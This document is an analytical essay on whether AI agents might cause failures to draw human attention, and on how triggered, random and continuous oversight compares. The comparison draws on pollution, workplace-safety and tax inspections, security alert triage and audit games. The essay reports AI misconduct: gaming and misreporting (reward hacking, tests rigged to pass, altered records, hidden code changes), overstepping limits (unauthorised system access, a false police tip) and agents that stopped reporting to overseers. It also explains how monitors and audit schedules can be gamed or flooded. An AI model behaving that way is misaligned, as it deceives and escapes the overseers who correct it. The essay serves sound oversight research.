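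Midway through training in that comparison run, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this as an inspection game in which the solver improved until the auditor had too little to gain from objecting. But the solver still gave wrong code in about 60% of its responses to the separate tasks, so there were still many errors to catch. The auditor's rewards offer a simpler explanation, since declining carried no penalty, while an invalid test lost it 2 points, twice what it earned for a catch.

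Being caught only hurt the solver in these experiments, so it had no reason to seek audits. That could change if the solver received the auditor's test and could try again. Agarwal and colleagues tried this after training, without rewarding the solver for the result. Revision corrected 15 programs and broke 4 for the solver trained with simple fixed rewards, but corrected 10 and broke 13 for the one trained with the controller. If training had counted the revised program, the first solver would have benefited from audits and might have learned to submit faulty drafts to get the auditor's test.

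For tasks where no automatic test can check the answer, Agarwal and colleagues propose combining triggered and random review. A more reliable judge, such as a human, examines every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. The draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and it is hidden from both models. An auditor that saves effort by not flagging answers therefore risks a penalty for what it missed. Agarwal and colleagues compare this to a result by the economist David Rahman, who showed that occasionally planting violations can keep a monitor honest.

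The random sample keeps the auditor working, but a low rate of random audits barely reduces the gain from setting off the trigger, as in the earlier model. If the judge's attention helped the solver more than the penalty hurt it, the solver could still benefit from wrong answers.

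## How have triggered and random inspections compared in practice?

Inspectors who choose their targets tend to find worse offenders than inspectors who draw names at random, and in the best direct comparison the targeted visits also did more good. Random inspections are better for measuring how common violations are, and they reach firms that have shown no warning signs. Almost everyone in these studies would rather have avoided inspection, so the results concern deterrence and concealment. They hardly bear on manufactured incidents, of which the clearest human example is firefighters who start fires.

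### Factories in Gujarat

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and the regulator could not decide where the extra visits went. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator chose which of the other plants to inspect as usual.

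The extra inspections barely improved compliance. At the end of the study, 59.5% of pollution measurements were within the legal limit at plants that had received neither the extra inspections nor a reminder letter. The inspections raised this by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly the size of the estimate's standard error, so chance could easily explain it. (The letters made no significant difference either.)

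Duflo and colleagues think the random inspections did so little because they went to the wrong plants. They turned up fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. The regulator visited half of all plants less than once a year, but those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits.

The experiment added random inspections to those the regulator already chose, so it could not directly compare equal numbers of each. The researchers therefore modeled a regulator who sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most, and they used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is the strongest evidence for targeting, but the size of the advantage depends on the model.

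The regulator performed this well despite having poor information. In the year before the study, it had taken pollution readings at only about 40% of the plants that later formed the comparison group. At 34% of them, at least one reading was over the limit, but the regulator issued only 7.5 closure orders per 100 plants.

Those last two figures suggest another reason why the random visits achieved so little. Duflo and colleagues report in a supplement that the officials who decided on punishments did not know which inspection reports came from the treatment group, so the extra reports probably met the same leniency as the rest. In the basic inspection game, inspecting a quarter of the time was enough to cancel the gain from violating, but only because every detected violation led to a fine. If only one in four did, the inspector would have to come every time to cancel that gain.

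### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

Other random inspections have worked better. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied California's workplace safety regulator, which inspected randomly chosen firms in hazardous industries between 1996 and 2006. The study compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison firms, injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 18%) and injury costs fell by 26% (roughly 8% to 51%). The study found no sign that inspections hurt firms' sales, employment or survival.

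The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had randomly selected firms, so they lacked a true control group and instead matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip selected firms. A review by the U.S. Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as "moderate", although the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

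The study did not compare random inspections with triggered ones either. Levine explained to Congress in 2012 why that is hard. About half of American workplace safety inspections follow an accident or a complaint. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector visits, so an inspection that follows a bad year will often look effective.

Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year, with some random variation. After a year with ten, an inspector visits, and the next year there are four again. The number may have fallen just as far without the inspection. People who review an AI agent only after its worst sessions can mistakenly credit the review for later improvement, because most of the sessions that follow would have been better anyway.

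Inspections can also change the records used to judge them. Inspectors often find incomplete injury logs and order the firm to improve them, which makes injuries appear to rise. Levine testified that the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. The California study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims.

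### A trigger followed by a lottery

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has combined triggered and random inspections. Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran in this form from 1999 to 2014, a high injury rate put a workplace on a list, and local offices that could not inspect every listed workplace chose among them at random. In 2008, a workplace could make the main list by reporting at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to lost, restricted or reassigned work. The average for private workplaces over the decade was 2.3. The rates came from 2006, so the 2008 inspections relied on two-year-old data.

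*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery to measure the inspections' effect. Its sample contained 16,141 listings, with some workplaces listed in more than one year. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%.

That figure is less secure than it looks. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that winning the lottery reduced serious injuries by only 3% in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

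Part of the gap exists because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Within four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces selected by the lottery and 28% of those not selected. Dividing the 3% by this 50-point difference gives an effect of about 6% per inspection, and even that is probably too high because the difference was larger in the early years. Other changes to the analysis must account for the rest of the gap.

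Other evaluations of the programme have also found weak effects. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) reports no statistically significant impacts, but cautions that it could have missed smaller benefits. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* compares workplaces just above the cutoff for getting on the list with those just below it, since the two groups should be much alike. Inspections lowered the rate of injuries that led to lost, restricted or reassigned work, but only in the following year, and had no effect on other injury rates.

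### Choosing a better trigger

Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections but different rules for choosing sites. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Which workplaces OSHA inspects | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Random draw from those with a high rate two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
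| Worst record over several years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from looking at a longer record, which needs no machine learning. One year's injury rate is noisy. As Conversable Economist points out, a firm that has one bad episode every 20 years and quickly corrects it could end up on the list, leaving an inspector little to improve.

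A trigger based on a longer record would also be harder to set off on purpose. If the rule averages four years, one bad year moves the average only a quarter as much as it moves a one-year rate, so an agent that wanted attention would have to fail more often or more seriously to get it. But a real deterioration would also take longer to show up.

The estimates in the table assume that firms would have behaved the same way under the new rules. But a firm that knows it is near the top of the list can expect a visit, while one with a good record can expect to be left alone. Conversable Economist suggests keeping some randomness for this reason. Neither this study nor the one in California measured how much the threat of inspection improves safety at workplaces that inspectors don't visit, which may be a large part of the purpose of random inspections.

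### What random audits can measure

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues report a Danish tax experiment that shows how much an overseer can learn from random audits. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. People evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer, had reported to the authority, and on 37% of the income that no third party had reported.

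Auditing only suspicious returns could not have produced these figures. If auditors find evasion in most of the returns they audit, they may be good at choosing returns or evasion may be widespread, and they need to check ordinary returns to find out which.

The following year, the researchers also tested deterrence by sending letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves of the sample. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) notes that announcing a high probability of audit raised substantial revenue. The reminder letters in Gujarat, which told plants about their obligations, had no such effect. The results may differ because the Danish letters changed what people expected the authority to do, although taxpayers and factories differ in many other ways.

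Measuring rare failures through random inspection takes a lot of work. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 sessions, 100 of which contain a serious failure, and a trigger flags 200 sessions, including 60 of those 100. Reviewers would find 60 failures by reading the flagged sessions, but only two on average by reading 200 sessions chosen at random.

However, the reviewers who rely on the trigger do not know that it missed 40 failures. To estimate that number, they have to sample the 9,800 sessions it did not flag. Reading 200 of those would turn up fewer than one failure on average, and reading 2,000 would turn up only about eight. The Danish researchers had an easier task because evasion of self-reported income was common. When failures are rare, a small random sample can show that the trigger is not missing a great many, but it cannot give a precise rate.

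### Firms that keep the trigger quiet

Employers report their own injury rates to OSHA, so a firm can stay off the inspection list by preventing injuries or by not reporting them. In an account published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a University of Pennsylvania researcher described the targeted firms that turned out to comply fully as "sheep in wolves' clothing". Inspectors missed many dangerous firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately or because their hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone.

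Johnson and colleagues worried that inspected firms might report fewer injuries afterwards to avoid another visit, so that part of the apparent benefit of inspections would be concealment. They therefore concentrated on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to hide. They also note that OSHA checked a random sample of reports against the firms' own logs, imposed large fines for inaccuracies, and found little misreporting. But these checks could not catch injuries that the employer never wrote down or the worker never mentioned.

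OSHA has also sent inspectors to workplaces that its main trigger would miss. ISHN's *Are you on OSHA's hit list?* reports that in the programme's fourth year, the agency added 200 randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries that had reported low rates. By 2025, it could also select workplaces whose rates were markedly below the industry average or that had failed to file a report (Claims Journal, 2025).

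Selecting firms with suspiciously low rates means that underreporting can also trigger an inspection. That should catch crude concealment, but a firm that knows the rule could report a rate close to the average. The random draw is harder to evade because a firm can't avoid it by changing the rate it reports.

### Why these studies say little about manufacture

A factory that fails an inspection may face a fine or a closure order, so it usually has a reason to hide incidents and none to cause them. None of these researchers tested whether firms provoked inspections, so the lack of such cases is not evidence that triggered oversight is safe to use on agents that benefit from it.

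The California results complicate this slightly, because inspections may have left some firms better off. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, mostly in indirect costs such as lost production. But a firm that wanted these savings would first have to let more of its workers get hurt. Under the federal programme, it would then wait about two years to enter a lottery for inspection, whereas a learner driver gets help within seconds. The firm could get much the same benefit by hiring a safety consultant.

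### Firefighters who start fires

A fire reliably brings a response, and a few firefighters start fires to take part in it. According to Firehouse's *USFA Studies Firefighter Arson*, the U.S. Fire Administration's special report *Firefighter Arson* (2003) examines individual cases, including "extreme" arsonists who deliberately endanger people's lives.

Known cases of arson by firefighters are rare. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Firefighter Arson* infers from media reports that there are probably more than 100 arrests a year in the United States, which has over a million firefighters. That is around one arrest per 10,000 firefighters each year. The arrest rate is a poor estimate of how many firefighters start fires, because some of those arrested may be innocent and many who start fires are presumably never caught. It also doesn't show whether firefighters start fires more often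 than other people.

Motives are even less certain. FireRescue1 notes that arson has attracted little research compared with other crimes, and that data on firefighters who commit it are even harder to find. The motives usually listed for arsonists in general are excitement, vandalism, revenge, hiding another crime, profit and extremism. Excitement is the most relevant here because it includes a desire for attention, recognition and the rush of the emergency response. A firefighter with this motive may discover the fire, report it and arrive first.

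Only some of these fires count as manufactured incidents. A firefighter who burns down a building for the insurance money would probably prefer the fire engines to come late, while one who wants to put the fire out in front of a crowd needs them to come. An investigator who knew only that a firefighter had lit the fire could not tell which motive was behind it.

The cases show that people sometimes cause the emergencies they are supposed to deal with, but are weak evidence of how often a trained agent would do the same. The arsonists know what they are doing and risk prison, while a learning program might not understand what it is doing or face any such punishment. Fire services cannot remove the incentive by responding at random, because they have to attend every serious fire. The prevention programmes that Firehouse describes rely instead on education, training, and criminal background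 and reference checks.

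## Does continuous monitoring remove the problem?

Continuous monitoring does not remove the problem by itself, because an agent gains from the response to an incident, and recording every step does not change when people respond. A system can log everything an agent does and still show people only the steps that trigger alarms. The agent then gets help more often after a failure than after ordinary work, just as it would without a log. In the driving experiments, supervisors watched every step, and the learners probably still learned to provoke takeovers.

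Monitoring removes the incentive only if people respond equally often to every kind of behaviour. This would happen if, for instance, someone read and corrected every session, but few organisations with many agents could afford that.

A complete log is still useful because it lets overseers audit sessions at random, including those in which no alarm fired. But they can do this only if they have time left after responding to alarms. The best evidence on whether they would have time comes from computer security, where organisations have recorded nearly everything for years.

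### From log to analyst

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that looks for signs of attack on their computers and networks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a SOC usually works. Monitoring tools compare activity on machines and networks with a set of detection rules and raise an alert for each match. A central system collects the alerts, and analysts then triage them, which means deciding whether each one deserves an investigation.

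Monitoring runs continuously, but people get involved only after an alert. One security operations center, described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), monitors between 1 and 10 million network connections a day. It counts an alert as a true positive if the investigation led to an incident report, so an alert that nobody investigated can't count as one, however serious the event behind it. A manufactured incident that led to a report would count as a success for the detection rule that caught it.

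According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest approach 1,000, but other published figures go well above 10,000. Part of this difference is probably because some figures include every match with a rule, while others include only what remains after automatic filtering. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool in one company's network.

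The most detailed measurements come from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of an American supercomputing centre received between 2018 and 2022. The daily number ranged from 24,000 to 134,000, and the team had nine members. If all nine had done nothing but triage for eight hours a day, even the lower figure would have left them about 11 seconds per alert. (From 2020, the SOC handled some alerts automatically, so its staff did not have to deal with all of them.)

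Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as old software the organisation had decided to keep. Benign triggers are false alarms in the sense used here, because nothing had gone wrong.

Even 0.01% of 115 million is more than 11,000 alerts, and the centre suffered only 11 successful attacks in that period. A single break-in can set off many alerts. In 2021, one compromised server produced about 1,100, nearly all of the same type. Despite their volume, network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks.

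### How extra alerts crowd out real ones

When a SOC already gets more alerts than its analysts can check, a more sensitive detector can reduce the number of real incidents they catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 concern real incidents. The analysts have time for 200 and cannot tell in advance which ones matter, so on average they reach 2 of the 10. The SOC then installs a more sensitive detector that adds another 1,000 alerts, 5 of which concern real incidents. The analysts now reach only a tenth of all alerts, so on average they catch 1.5 of the 15 real incidents.

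Manufactured incidents could do the same damage with far fewer alerts, because they tend to look serious. Suppose that in the original SOC, AI agents cause 100 incidents a day and the analysts deal with these first. That leaves time for only 100 of the other 1,000 alerts, and the team reaches 1 of the 10 incidents that the agents didn't cause.

Overload also reduces what an agent can gain from an incident but, like a less accurate trigger in the earlier model, it does so only by leaving most real incidents unanswered. An agent that is still learning might also find that more serious incidents still get a response.

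SOCs try to cope by ranking their alerts. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which scores an alert higher if its rule is severe or rarely fires, if the same machine has recently produced many alerts or several different kinds, or if the alerts do not follow a regular pattern. They measured the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5. Across eight datasets, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and a weighted combination of all five criteria averaged 0.92.

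That is a large improvement, but real attacks are so rare that a good ranking can still leave a lot to read. If a day brings 10,000 false alerts, a true alert sits behind an average of 5,000 of them in a random order, 2,800 in a ranking with an AUROC of 0.72, and 800 in one with an AUROC of 0.92. Because these are averages, some true alerts will be at the top and others will be too far down for anyone to reach.

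### Limited inspectors and opponents who adapt

The eight datasets were recordings, so the attackers in them could not react to the ranking as real opponents can. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who sees every alert, knows the defender's policy and remembers which alerts the defender has investigated, but does not know which ones the defender will pick this time. The defender sees only the alerts and can investigate a limited number in each half-hour period.

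Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a defender against each other. They started with simple policies for each side and found each side's best mixture of them. They then trained a new policy for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's mixture, added it to the collection and repeated the process. The defender's final policy is partly random, so even an attacker who knows it cannot be sure which alerts the defender will skip.

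In tests with a widely used intrusion detection tool, ordinary traffic produced about 92,000 false alerts per period, and the defender could typically investigate around 1,000. The learned policy did 50% better than spreading investigations evenly across alert types, which in turn did much better than following the tool's built-in priorities. Uetz and colleagues, by contrast, found that ranking by severity beat a random order. A fixed ranking works well on recorded attacks, but an opponent who knows the ranking can choose attacks that trigger alerts the defender rarely checks.

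The learned policy was also fairly robust. Its results were only about 5% worse when the defender misjudged how many attacks the opponent could mount. In a second test, on credit card fraud, the policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. Two earlier game-theoretic methods sometimes did worse there than spreading effort evenly, mainly because they planned for one period at a time.

An agent that wanted attention would use a fixed ranking in the opposite way, by causing whatever kind of incident ranked highest. Tong and colleagues also recommend always inspecting the types of alert that harmless activity almost never sets off. This is sensible against an attacker, but it means an agent that wants a response can guarantee one by setting off one of those alerts.

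Inspectors differ in what they can check, which limits the defender further. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers a hospital that audits how its employees use patients' records. The hospital publishes the probability of an audit for each kind of access and sets a level of punishment. An employee then chooses the violation that benefits them most. Heavy fines also harm the hospital by making employees fearful and less productive, so it cannot simply set the fine as high as possible.

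The original model has a single inspector who can check one target at a time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) allows several inspectors, each of whom can check only some of the targets, as a manager might be able to audit only direct reports. Its main result is an efficient way to find a nearly optimal combination of audit probabilities and punishment under these limits.

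The limits can matter more than the total number of inspectors. Suppose only one specialist can read five kinds of log, and can check one kind a day. The five audit probabilities then add up to at most 100%, so at least one is 20% or less, which is below the 25% needed to deter violations in the basic inspection game. Hiring ten more people who cannot read these logs would not help, but training a second specialist or raising the fine from 6 to more than 8 would.

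Both audit games assume that a violator would rather avoid an audit. Without that assumption, even random audits can depend on what the agent does, because the best policy usually checks some targets more often than others. Suppose overseers randomly audit 40% of an agent's payments and 5% of its text edits. An agent that benefits from audits can raise its chance of one by making an unnecessary payment. To prevent this, overseers would have to audit every task the agent can choose between at the same rate.

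### Decoys and attention

Sometimes an attacker wants to set off alarms. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models attackers who produce decoy alerts so that the operators of an industrial plant overlook a real attack. Operators in the model can abandon an inspection when a new alert arrives, and a flood of alerts makes them stressed and slower.

The proposed defence temporarily makes some alerts less noticeable, for instance by muting them, so that an operator can finish the current inspection. Suppose an inspection takes 20 seconds, alerts arrive at random every 20 seconds on average, and the operator always switches to the newest visible one. Huang and Zhu's formula for the simplest case then gives the operator a 37% chance of finishing an inspection. Hiding the next alert raises this to 74%, and hiding the next two raises it to 92%.

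If decoys double the arrival rate, hiding two alerts lets the operator finish only 68% of inspections. The formula depends on the arrival rate multiplied by the inspection time, so halving the inspection time would make up for twice as many alerts. Hiding more alerts also helps, but each additional one helps less, while the penalty for leaving alerts uninspected grows steadily. Huang and Zhu therefore use Q-learning to decide how many to hide after each type of alert. In simulations, this reduced the risk from decoys by up to 20%.

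An outside attacker who uses decoys and an agent that causes incidents to get help both make other people's incidents wait longer. The attacker wants to divert attention, and gains if the operator never finishes with the decoys. The agent wants to attract attention, and gains only if somebody deals with its incident properly. Decoys also tend to do little damage, so a good triage system can often mark them as unimportant. A manufactured incident may be a genuine failure that somebody has to fix, so hiding it could be dangerous.

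### When more monitoring only creates more work

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) show in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* how letting AI do more of the monitoring, a natural reaction to overload, can fail if the monitoring is only partly effective. In their model, a regulator chooses a detection technology and a firm chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch.

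Because penalties are limited in the model, the firm may comply fully, do harm until the regulator recognises it and then stop, or keep redesigning. AI monitoring can move the firm from constant redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below this threshold, the regulator may detect more violations without reducing the total harm, because the firm replaces each violation with another. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper.

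*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article, emphasises how quickly an agency learns to recognise new patterns of conduct. It suggests the same contest occurs with phishing, robocalls and investment scams.

Jin and colleagues find that congestion is worst when people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. The AI's false-positive rate then matters as much as its detection rate. To see why, suppose AI agents complete 100,000 sessions a day, 100 of those sessions contain a serious failure, and reviewers can read 500 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random.

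| Failures flagged | Good sessions flagged | Total flags | Failures that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 41 |
| 99% | 2% | 2,097 | 24 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 480 | 80 |

False positives from the monitor that detects the most failures take up most of the reviewers' time, so they find the fewest failures with it. They find the most with the monitor that detects the fewest, because they can read everything it flags. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers should therefore judge a monitor by how many failures its reviewers find.

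In Jin and colleagues' model, the firm loses when the regulator catches it. If an agent instead benefits from review, fewer false positives can strengthen its incentive to fail. A failed session has a 41% chance of review under the first monitor in the table and an 80% chance under the third, while a good session is almost never reviewed. If review adds 5 to the agent's return and failing subtracts 1, the net gain from failing rises from about 1 under the first monitor to about 3 under the third. The third monitor is still better at catching failures, but whoever installs it has more reason to ensure that review does not improve the agent's return.

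### Tired reviewers

Organisations could avoid alarms by having a person approve every step. In principle, this makes the response equally likely whatever the agent does, but in practice people stop paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face a stream of requests from an agent approve them without looking closely. It also applies an older idea from automation research, that the more reliably a system works, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

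The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and contains no new experiment. They discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a long plan.

Experiments on security alerts give some support to the worry about attention. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises an earlier study in which participants learned to judge alarms from examples. Real threats made up 52% of the training alarms for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group trained on mostly false alarms missed more threats and also mistook more false alarms for real ones. Another study found that people became worse at spotting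 malicious emails as such emails became rarer.

If attention fades mainly during ordinary work, approval of every step can gradually turn into failure-triggered oversight. Suppose a fresh reviewer properly examines 60% of ordinary steps and 90% of those that look like failures. If attention is again worth 5 to the agent and it loses 1 by causing an incident, its expected net gain from causing one is 0.5. After a few weeks, the reviewer examines only 10% of ordinary steps but still 80% of apparent failures, and the gain rises to 2.5, even though the official procedure has not changed. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents respond to a shift like this.

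Mitchell and colleagues are more concerned about a different feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries, simplified plans, and plans whose problems users are unlikely to notice. This would reward agents for concealing problems rather than for manufacturing incidents.

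Organisations can at least measure reviewer fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving just as often. Organisations can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them. The organisation decides when to run these tests, so an agent cannot trigger them by failing.

### Firms under continuous compliance monitoring

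Regulators are starting to require continuous monitoring of AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how those systems perform in use. But the provider does most of this monitoring, and an outside auditor may check only some of the reports.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this arrangement. A firm reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports. In most versions, an auditor compares four of the reports with the true figure. The firms follow fixed scripts and have no payoffs, so the simulation tests audit rules and is not evidence of how real firms behave.

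The first weakness is a predictable schedule. A firm that knows the audit dates can report honestly on those days and overstate its figure by 0.05 the rest of the time, and no audit in the simulation catches it. When the auditor draws the dates at random and keeps them secret, a firm that always overstates gets caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that tries to guess the dates lasts 2.1 rounds.

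Auditing every round would close that gap, but a firm could still exploit the margin the auditor has to allow for sampling error. This margin grows as a report covers fewer cases, from about 0.031 with 1,000 cases to about 0.098 with 100. A firm that bases its figure on 100 cases can therefore overstate it by 0.05 in every round and pass every audit. With a minimum sample size, the auditor would catch this at the first audit, but would also flag a firm that really did have few cases.

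Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor who normally checks two rounds but, after seeing a suspicious difference, checks every later round. For a firm that always overstates its figure, this halved misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with four regular audits. It had no effect on a firm that knew the two regular dates and was honest on them. A firm that wanted audits could get eight instead of two by filing one suspicious report at the first regular check.

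## Do language-model agents manufacture incidents?

There is no known case of a language-model agent causing a failure because of the response it would bring. A search of research papers, company reports and news from 2025 and 2026 found agents that cheated on tasks, broke into outside systems and sent a false tip to the police, but no evidence that they did so because of the response. The search did not cover system cards (the documents companies publish with each new model) or benchmarks of when agents should ask for help, so it could have missed a case. The closest evidence mostly points to the opposite problem, in which agents carry on or keep quiet when they should involve a human.

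### Cheating on tests

Manufacturing an incident can be a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In one, the scoring rules reward the wrong thing, and in the other, the environment has a gap that lets the agent skip the challenge. An on-call agent that got credit for an engineer's repairs would have an opportunity for the first kind, because it could cause faults and still follow the scoring rules exactly.

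The familiar examples in language models involve fooling automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes coding agents that write the expected test results into their programs, and agents that call a search tool but guess the answer anyway. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audit their own training environments and list similar shortcuts, such as lookup tables and solutions the agent could find in the environment. These shortcuts avoid work, but they don't involve breaking something so that somebody will fix it.

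*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested agents in small grid worlds, argues that reward hacking results from training capable models on imperfect measures of success, rather than from particular training choices. If so, an agent whose reward included the benefits of a rescue might well learn to exploit them. But the argument is general, and the agent would still have to discover the rescue by chance during training.

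### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a very large search for misbehaviour. The search followed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

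Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic found that in all four, the models were trying to solve the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

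The scan is weak evidence about manufactured incidents because it searched for something else. If an agent broke its own program to get an engineer's help, the log might contain no web address, and the first pass would discard it. A scan can also miss what it searches for, as when Anthropic's earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set with internet access that turned out to contain the fourth incident.

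### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task is a better explanation for this than a bid for attention. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one of those pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site with a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message. Claude asked the police to get in touch and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

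Filling in the form is an obvious example task on a page like that, and people who send tips often ask for a reply. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. So the model could have written this message without any tendency to seek a response from the police.

The tip also brought the model no benefit. The site marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost 12 weeks later. The tip would be a manufactured incident only if earlier training had rewarded the model for the responses that such reports brought. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened.

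Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other unintended actions, such as exploiting a software flaw and avoiding a fee for data. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That is nearly the opposite of seeking attention, because an agent that wanted a human's help could have stopped and asked.

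More data could change this assessment. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. If Claude submitted forms more often on pages where a person was likely to reply than on otherwise similar pages, that would be a reason to investigate further.

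An agent can also cause an incident while trying to reach somebody. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This looks like confusion, because renaming the account did nothing to bring the reply it needed.

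Other agents raise alarms about failures they did not cause. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an Anthropic experiment in which Claude raised concerns about a new model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude continued after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. Claude was seeking attention, but the researchers had written the failure into the scenario.

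Anthropic has also published case studies of models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions. Their actions included altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy. The coaching shows that a model may try to influence how people act. The other actions mostly involve misleading overseers, which is closer to concealment than to manufacturing incidents.

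### Agents that stopped reporting to humans

*Avalon-M1* provides some of the best evidence on how training can change whether agents contact people. Zarov and colleagues trained a single language model to fill every role in an organisation, where one agent acted as chief executive and hired up to eight specialists. The agents worked under a time limit, and training gave them all the same credit for the group's result.

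The researchers then took ten versions of the model from different points in training and ran each 30 times through three scenarios that were not part of the training:

- In the takeover scenario, the agents could take control away from a human committee, or report concerns to an independent inspector-general.
- In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report, and could tell a regulator.
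- In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the model to join an attack that would win them credit for work they had not done. It could alert the team running the evaluation.

| Scenario | Reporting at step 50 | Lowest level | Reporting at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
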